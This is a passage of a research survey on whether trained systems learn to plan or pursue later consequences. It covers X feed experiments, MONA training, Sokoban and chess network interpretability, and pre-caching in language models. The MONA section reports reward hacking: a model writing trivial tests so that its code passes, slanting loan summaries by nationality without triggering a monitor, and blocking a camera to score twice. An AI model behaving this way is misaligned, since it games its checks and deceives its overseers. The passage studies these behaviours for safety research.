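The best recent field evidence comes from X (formerly Twitter). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final sample had 4,965 people.

Among users who had chosen the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made users more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, and neither change affected partisanship or hostility between the parties. The asymmetry probably arises because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. However, users who had chosen the chronological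 feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

By contrast, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. The participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the experiments are weak evidence about slow changes. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which replacing the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. That experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, and doing so on X had no effect either.

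The X experiment shows an auto-induced shift, because the feed changed which accounts people followed, and those accounts supply part of what the feed can show them later. It doesn't show that the system learned to cause the shift. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so an algorithm that only ranked posts by how many likes they would get today could have led people to the same activists as a side effect. The experiment also didn't establish that there was an incentive to cause the shift. The algorithmic feed increased engagement, but nobody showed that the change in users' opinions or followed accounts caused the increase.

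The field experiments varied only which feed a person saw. To find a learned strategy, researchers would have to vary how a recommender is trained or selected, then compare versions with similar accuracy, as in the news simulation. The outer loop can also be a company's own choices rather than software. If a company tried several versions of a feed for a month each and kept the one with the most use at the end, it would be selecting on later consequences, even if every version had learned only to predict the next click.

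### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The unit test treats short-sightedness as something to preserve, but a purely short-sighted agent is no use for tasks that need preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get useful preparation without rewarding an agent for its later results. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximises

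$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The approval term, $r^A$, is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. In the heating example, an engineer would rate the decision to heat at three o'clock without waiting to see how warm the room was at five. Rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier actions.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want, none of which would have been enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this includes all later states and rewards, whereas MONA limits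 it to the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received the same step-by-step rewards under both methods. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced training on the first step.

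In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program, which was scored on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

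In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average score without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent exceeded this score without alerting a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

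The last setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original researchers' released data, that the ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this behaviour. So MONA doesn't work merely by keeping agents from discovering the exploit.

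### What MONA costs

Training with MONA loses any benefit that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reward $r^A$ equals the future reward that the best policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If $r^A$ reflects the future reward that an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In practice, how much is lost depends on the overseer, and the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still detect and correct.

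Trying to improve the approval by basing it on results can bring the problem back. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each episode, and the result served as the approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would detect the applicant's nationality.

Heath tried to replace perfect approval on the grid with approval learned from examples. In the best run, the agent did not hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about learned approval, because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that had barely learned the task would be unlikely to have learned the hack.

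MONA also doesn't stop hacks that take a single step, such as a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur, since an agent may set up a later hack by accident when the first move looks good in the short term. The unit test suggests a further gap. If developers trained many MONA agents and kept the ones with the best final results, they would add an outer loop that rewards later consequences, and the incentive proof doesn't cover that loop.

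## Inside game-playing networks: plans in Sokoban and look-ahead in chess

The cooperating learners in the prisoner's dilemma were too simple to hold a forecast. Networks that play games are large enough to hold one, and the rules of a game are simple enough that researchers can guess what form it would take. Researchers have closely studied two such networks, one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and one that plays chess. The Sokoban network gives the best evidence so far that training on reward can produce planning. The chess network is a less clear case because its training data came from a program that plans.

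### Sokoban and extra time

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used a model-free algorithm to train a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers analysed, each square has 32 numbers in each of three layers, and the network updates them by applying the same small rules to every square and its neighbours. The network makes three passes, called *ticks*, through all three layers before each move, and its memory carries over from one move to the next.

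After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Three rival networks with some planning structure built in solved between 56% and 84%. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, looking for signs such as coping with new levels and learning from little data. Good rules of thumb could perhaps explain both, but the agent also did better when it had more time, which is more suggestive of planning.

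Researchers give the network more time with *thinking steps*, in which it receives the same board again and its chosen move isn't carried out. Each thinking step adds three ticks. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%. The gain was largest on levels with long solutions. When the agent needed the extra steps to solve a level, going without them led it to put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes.

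The trained agent also gains extra ticks on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and six thinking steps eliminate about three quarters of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced some of the circles, and the total number of idle steps stayed about the same. Training on reward apparently led the agent to delay at the points where more computation helps.

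None of this requires a plan, since any calculation that settles gradually would benefit from more ticks. Researchers had to look at the activations to find out what the network used the ticks for.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan for Sokoban would be stored square by square. They defined two facts about each square:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
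- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

These facts depend on what this particular agent goes on to do, so Bush and colleagues let it play each level to the end and then labelled the earlier boards. They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probes had 160 weights and used only the activations at the square in question.

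These probes did far better than baseline probes that received the raw board. Scores were averaged over the five possible answers, because a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about most squares. Widening the probes' input from one square to a 3-by-3 patch helped the baseline a lot but barely helped the probes on the network, so the network seems to store information about each square's future at that square.

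The baseline matters more here than in most tasks because Sokoban involves no chance and the agent sees the whole board, so in principle its future moves follow from the board and its policy. But a small linear probe can't work out a route from a few raw squares, so the network must have computed most of the route itself.

Across the whole board, the decoded directions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Some are wrong, more often for the agent's own movements than for the boxes'. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on difficult levels and could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead, which is further than the effective horizon of about 33 steps given by the discount factor Bush and colleagues used.

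Bush and colleagues also followed the decoded paths from tick to tick. In one level, the path first took a box down through a corridor, the shortest way to a target. Pushing the box that way would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the path changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the paths led two boxes to the same target until one path switched to a different target.

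These are selected examples from levels that the researchers designed by hand, and it is easy to read too much deliberation into a few pictures. However, a broader test by Bush and colleagues supports the same interpretation. They gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes and applied their probes at each of the 15 ticks. The decoded paths matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

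### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues then changed the paths to see whether the agent's behaviour changed with them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the long route's first step to the square where that route began. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from random, untrained probes.

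| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random baselines are rather high, and their standard deviations are very large (33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route), so some random vectors must have diverted the agent far more often than others. Disturbing the squares of the short route, even with a random vector, may sometimes be enough to send the agent elsewhere. The result for boxes in the first layer is therefore not very strong. The third-layer result for boxes, where random vectors diverted a box only 4% of the time, is hard to explain unless the network uses the stored path.

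Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of the test on about 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. They changed the activations at one square and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. Changing the direction encoded for a box worked in 49.3% of cases, while changing the direction encoded for the agent worked in only 7.1%. Many of the failures with boxes involved pushes that would have got the box stuck. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious deadlock, the success rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

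So the agent's route was the easier of the two to change in the handmade levels, but much harder in the standard levels. This is probably because the network uses the agent's route only while the agent isn't pushing a box. In the handmade levels the agent was walking to the boxes, while in the standard levels it was often already pushing one.

Bush and colleagues also checked when the paths appeared in training. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the two facts and how many more levels, out of 1,000, the agent solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent benefited reliably from extra time only once the paths were fairly well formed. Many things improve together early in training, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence. But it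 is consistent with the results of the interventions, and a benefit that appeared long before the paths would have counted against the planning account.

### How the network builds a path

A probe can show that a path exists without showing how the network arrived at it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looking at its *channels*. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so it forms a map of the board.

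Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 map future movement. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second direction until the first box has passed. Another 16 channels mark objects or the agent's next action, and the researchers couldn't interpret the remaining 21.

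The network starts a path by activating a few squares next to each box and each target. Small sets of weights, which the paper calls *plan extension kernels*, then extend the path. A forward kernel in the "right" channel copies activity from a square to the one on its right, and a backward kernel copies it to the one on its left. The kernels that let a path turn are weaker, so the network tends to extend a path in a straight line while it can.

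Building a path from both ends is faster than building it from one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 7, so the box must leave squares 1 to 6 to the right. "Right" is first active on square 1, because of the box, and on square 6, because of the target. One extension adds squares 2 and 5, and a second adds 3 and 4, completing the path. Starting from the box alone would take five extensions.

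Obstacles produce negative values, which spread along a path through the same kernels as positive ones. If there is a wall on square 4, the backward kernel carries its negative value to squares 3, 2 and 1, until "right" weakens on the box's own square and a different direction can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

When more than one route is open, channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until only the strongest stays active. In one test level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active on the first tick, but within about two steps the slightly stronger one shut off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

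To check that the 59 path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what those channels had stored from the previous step, so that each had to start again from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried erasing a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. The other channels evidently contribute something, but the path channels hold most of the long-term information.

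Reading the channels directly also gave better control over the agent than probes did. Changing the agent-movement channels altered the agent's action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The probes had partly relied on channels that only correlated with the path. The researchers found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

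### Is this planning?

In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once and no number representing each plan's value. The thinking time a level needed also didn't match the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. The later work revises the finding about holding several plans, since it shows two routes active together and a mechanism that picks one.

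However, it doesn't supply the missing value. The agent loses reward with every step, so the shorter of two routes is usually better, but the activity along a path doesn't record the path's length. The agent tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the researchers could exploit this reliance on timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

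The network still seems to belong at the top of the four-level scale. It represents sequences of pushes that it hasn't made, discards those that run into obstacles, and lets the rest compete before it acts. Its standard for comparing them is crude, but many designed search programs also rely on rules of thumb. Discarding blocked sequences is the main way it meets Bush and colleagues' requirement that an agent evaluate its plans.

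The network also contains part of a world model. The "right" kernels encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the negative values encode that it can't enter a wall. Unlike the two-weight controller for the delayed system, which merged its forecast with its response, this network keeps them separate, with one set of weights extending paths and other channels turning the finished path into a move. The researchers could therefore adjust the plan extension kernels on their own. When they multiplied these kernels by 1.4, the network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level. The world model covers where boxes go, but nobody has found a full prediction of the next board.

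Taufeeque and colleagues also present the network as the first clear example of a *mesa-optimiser* that acts in an environment, meaning a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. They cite the missing penalty for length as evidence that its goal differs from the training reward. The case for internal reasoning is good, but "goals of its own" overstates a preference that is fixed in the weights, concerns only boxes and targets, and departs from the reward in a way the researchers call benign.

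### How much did the design help?

DRC's training objective had no term for predicting moves or boards, and the network had no planning module. But its design favours the kind of algorithm that emerged. The network applies the same weights three times before each move, so it can easily learn to refine an answer in steps. Its memory is laid out like the board, so it can store each part of a route at the corresponding position.

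Comparisons between networks suggest that repetition matters less than keeping the board layout. Guez and colleagues tested a network with the same three layers and three repeats but without the board layout, and it solved 74% of levels. Two networks that kept the layout but had no repeats or memory solved 92% and 96%. A version of DRC with nine different layers and no repeats learned more slowly at first but eventually performed about as well as the original. These scores don't show whether the networks plan, but Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning inside the nine-layer version and inside a residual network, or ResNet, which passes each board through its layers only once.

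Repeated computation therefore makes iterative planning easier to learn, but doesn't seem to be necessary for it, so building repeated computation into a network only slightly weakens the claim that planning arose unprompted. Giving the network a grid-shaped memory that matches the board weakens the claim more, since all the networks with evidence of planning had one. This is still a weaker hint towards planning than the gap-filling network in Freeman and colleagues' pole-balancing agent, because a grid-shaped memory would be just as suitable for storing where the walls are.

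The training algorithm did include one term about the future, which trained the network to estimate its discounted return, as is usual for this type of algorithm. Like an entry in a Q-table, that estimate doesn't specify which box goes where. The term may have led the network to compute whether a level was still solvable, but no experiment has separated its effect from that of the reward.

The task, too, was chosen because it calls for planning. Bush and colleagues have preliminary results for a second game, a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

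### Chess in a single pass

Chess offers a test on a much larger network. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network alone, without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Given a position, it outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Even so, it has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

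Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each of which has one winning first move and a known best line of play. They kept the roughly 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network represents that third move when it chooses the first.

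They tested this in three ways. The first was *activation patching*, an intervention that copies activations from one run of a network into another. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed a lot but the weaker network's choice changed little. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations on a single square with those from the altered one. The effect is measured in the *log odds* of the correct move,

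$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives it. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle lowered them by only 0.55.

The second line of evidence concerns *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. For a given board position, this head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting all the others to zero had a much smaller effect.

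Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. For example, 29 "rook heads" connect squares that a rook could travel between. In the puzzle above, Jenner and colleagues could stop these heads from passing on information from h4, which should keep the network from accounting for what a rook would do there. Across the puzzles with longer lines of play, blocking the heads for the piece that makes the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the study's best evidence for consequence modelling, because the rook isn't on h4 yet in the position that Leela receives.

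For the third test, the researchers trained a probe to predict the square of the third move, given the square of the first. It was right 92% of the time when applied after layer 12. The same kind of probe scored 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe alone could not account for the higher accuracy.

All three results come from puzzles selected to be hard for shallow rules but solvable by this network. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They followed a single line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares several lines. Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, although a player who thinks two turns ahead has to account for that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these positions to matter, or that hiding it may not make the first move look worse.

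### Seven moves and two branches

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low but still better than on a random network, and Cruz puts the limit of the network's look-ahead at about that point.

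Cruz also tested 609 positions in which Leela was almost evenly split between two good lines of play. If the network compares the lines, disrupting one should favour the other. Patching the third-move square of one line did often raise the probability of the other line's first move. This is some evidence for planning in the strict sense, which involves comparing action sequences. But the two first moves share 100% of the probability, so one will tend to rise when the other falls, however the network scores them. The result also doesn't show that the network works through each line.

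The head in layer 12 is most active when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else. It responds to this pattern whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five. The head could be performing a general step of look-ahead that is applied again later in the line, or it could be detecting a common type of sacrifice. It matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head matters more when it doesn't, which looks more like a collection of specialised tricks than one procedure. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

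The Sokoban work explained more because the researchers could read the algorithm from the network's weights. There is good evidence that Leela represents future moves and that these representations affect its choice of move, but there is no account of how it finds those moves. It is safe to say that Leela models consequences, and plausible that it plans.

### Correct moves that the network discards

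Even when Leela has found the right line, it doesn't always play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied which moves the network would choose if it stopped early, by passing the activations after each layer through the part of the network that normally turns the last layer's activations into a move. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer but no longer ranked first by the final layer. They call these *forgotten puzzles*.

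Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the best line ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two. Leela could find the later moves in these puzzles, because the researchers had kept only those in which it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the correct first move.

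With so many layers to read from, a few would give the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one mate in two, setting a single attention weight in layer 12 to zero cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of the little probability the move had came from look-ahead. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the final step of the last layer.

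The network usually replaces the correct move with a safer one. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network preferred a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The researchers measured how much each layer's choices favoured factors such as the safety of one's own king, and found that the late layers shifted from attack towards caution.

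They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats in layer 13, just before the override, and Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The unmodified network fails every puzzle in that set, so any change can only improve the score. The general set of 10,000 puzzles is a fairer test. There, the same setting gained 519 solutions and lost 129, raising the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random changes of the same size did much worse.

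Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. In those cases there was no correct answer for steering to recover, so part of its effect must come from making the network play more aggressively, which helps because puzzle solutions are so often aggressive. The experiment supports the view that a preference for safe moves overrides look-ahead, but 71.7% is probably too high an estimate of how often that is the whole explanation.

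In a forgotten puzzle, forward projection raises the probability of the right move, but something else determines which move ranks first. So a bad move is poor evidence that a network can't look ahead, and finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict what it will do.

### Trained on the answers of a search

The main reason for caution about Leela is the source of its training data. Jenner and colleagues note that this network learned by imitating the results of *Monte Carlo tree search* run with an earlier network. This is a designed planning method that tries out continuations from the current position and returns most often to the moves that look best. If the search visits move $a$ a total of $N(a)$ times, the training target for that move is its share of the visits,

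$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)},$$

and training adjusts the network's own probabilities $p(a)$ to reduce

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a).$$

Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether this target was wrong there. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The target was therefore almost always right, so the error comes from the network. Cautious play probably works well in the ordinary games the network learned from, and these positions most likely never came up in them.

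The same figures show how much the training data contained. The target specifies only the next move, not the third or the fifth. Training did not dictate how the network should match the search in a single pass, and the network could have done so with a very large store of patterns. In that respect its look-ahead is emergent. But the targets in hard positions were good because a planner had already looked ahead, and training a network to imitate a planner closely enough pushes it towards computing something similar.

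This weakens the claim of unprompted planning much more than DRC's repeated ticks do. DRC had to discover workable sequences of pushes by trial and error, guided only by reward, whereas Leela was given the conclusions of a search and had to learn how to reach them. Leela shows that look-ahead can develop in a network given only a planner's answers, but not that it would develop without the planner. A useful comparison would be a network of the same design trained on the results of games played without any search.

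## Inside language models: how far they prepare for later words

Leela learned to imitate a program that plans. Language models' training data also contains the results of planning, because people often know how a sentence or a verse will end before they write it. But the basic training objective is only to predict the next token, and a transformer can often look back for information instead of preparing it in advance. Most causal experiments on how much models prepare have used rhymes and small grammatical choices, where it is fairly clear what a prepared word would be.

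### How later words train earlier computation

Suppose a transformer is learning from the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". At "records", the network only has to predict "is", but its activations there are still available when it predicts "accountant". If a different computation at "records" would have made "accountant" more probable, training shifts the weights towards that computation, even if it doesn't help predict "is".

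Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this down by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the training signal is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the position itself, while those with $j > i$ adjust the computation at one position to improve a later prediction. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms with $j = i$ and 2,016 with $j > i$. Counting terms overstates the pressure to prepare, though. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the signal during the training of Pythia-410M, an open research model with 410 million weights, and found that the part for the immediate prediction was consistently larger.

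This signal rewards preparation for words that are already in the training text. Whatever the model predicts, training supplies the correct word before the next prediction, a practice called *teacher forcing*. The model's outputs never change the text that follows, so basic training gives it no direct experience of their consequences.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why a probe at one position might be able to read a word that comes five positions later. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something now that only later predictions need. *Breadcrumbs* are features that the network computes for the present prediction and that also help with later ones. For example, a network may work out that a story is in the past tense in order to predict the next verb, and the same information helps it predict the verb after that.

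To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained short-sighted transformers by removing every term with $j > i$ from the training signal. Later positions could still read earlier activations, but errors at later positions no longer adjusted the computation at earlier ones. This training does not reward pre-caching, so the network has to rely on breadcrumbs. The *myopia gap* is how much worse this network predicts than an ordinary one.

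The researchers first made up a task in which pre-caching should help a lot. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the right answer is simply $x_n$. If it is on, the right answer is

$$\sin(10x_{n-1}) + \sin(10x_{n-2}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10}).$$

If the first layer computes the sine of $10x_n$ at position $n$, even though it is never part of the answer there, the second layer at a later position only has to collect ten sines and add them. Otherwise the second layer has to compute a complicated function of ten numbers all at once.

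Ordinary training found the efficient method. Linear probes could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the first layer at position $n$. They couldn't have computed this sine from $x_n$ themselves, because the two are almost uncorrelated. The network learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which left about a 10% chance that any particular sine would ever be needed. Its loss, scaled by how often the switch was on, ranged from 0.003 to 0.096 depending on that frequency. The short-sighted networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and a network that always answers zero would have scored 1.26. So next-step training can produce preparation that has no immediate use, at least where the task strongly rewards it.

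Natural text rewards it much less. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on the same text:

| Version of GPT-2 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Short-sighted training | 3.40 |
| Short-sighted, but reading the earlier activations of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the short-sighted model typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower. It still got about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text to read. The model in the third row could devote its computation to the next token, because another network had already done any preparation for it, yet it was only 0.02 better than the ordinary model. Ordinary GPT-2 therefore seems to sacrifice very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later words, which fits the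 breadcrumbs explanation.

The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion. The researchers took models that had already had ordinary training and continued it in either the ordinary or the short-sighted form. The short-sighted versions may therefore have kept some of their earlier pre-caching, in which case the true gap would be larger. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for distant preparation. It is also uncertain whether short-sighted training leads to a truly short-sighted network, because the proof assumes a much simpler loss function than a real transformer has.

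Arithmetic gives clearer evidence. GPT-2 networks trained to multiply a four-digit number by an eight-digit one got 99% right with ordinary training and 26% with short-sighted training. Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so an ordinary network can use those positions to work on the product. With padding to ten digits, the ordinary network got 99% of the hardest products right. The short-sighted network got 39% without the extra padding and only 5% with it. The longer input probably made the relevant digits harder to find, and short-sighted training didn't reward the network for using the extra positions.

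### Two conditions for hidden planning

Pre-caching concerns what a computation is for. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ask instead what a representation of a later word causes. They require two things before they call a language model's hidden computation planning:

- *Forward planning*: an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it at some later position.
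- *Backward planning*: the same representation also causes the model to produce words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model is continuing "The capital of Texas" and already has a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas". If erasing that representation stops the model from later writing "Austin", the model meets the condition for forward planning. It probably doesn't meet the condition for backward planning, because the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called.

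These conditions are weaker than those for planning on the four-level scale, since neither requires the model to compare alternatives. A model anticipates if it meets only the first condition. It projects forward if it also meets the second, because its estimate of a later word then helps determine the present one.

### Working through "an accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" can test whether a language model prepares for later words, because it depends on how the following word begins. Hanna and Ameisen gave models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". They used five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

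To see what happened inside, they used *transcoders*. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one part of a model's layer while passing everything through a very large set of *features*, most of which are inactive at any moment. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, so researchers can label it by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more probable. They can then trace which features raise the activity of which others. For the accountant sentence, Qwen-3 14B works roughly like this:

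1. At the word "is", features for accounting and for words that start with "acc" become active.
2. These activate other features that make "an" more probable.
3. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

Of the five model sizes, only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when "an" was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the two in between improved with size. An overall score would have hidden this difference, because "a" is correct in 353 of the 458 test items, so a model that always wrote "a" would still have got 77% right.

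When the researchers supplied the correct article, the smaller models produced the intended noun in a fair share of cases, so an inability to produce the noun doesn't explain their failures. In a similar task about animals leaving a group, small models gave the correct number of remaining dogs but used the wrong verb, writing "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then changed the activity of the features for the coming noun. Setting these features to zero made "an" less probable where a model had correctly chosen it, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more probable where a model had wrongly chosen "a". The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which had far fewer such features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Boosting random features didn't help. These changes had little effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the model writes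 "a" by default and needs information about the noun only to write "an".

One of two simpler explanations is that the features for "accountant" happen to resemble the model's output for "an", with no separate step connecting them. To test this, the researchers changed the noun features while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt about as often as it helped, so most of their influence passes through features that specifically promote "an".

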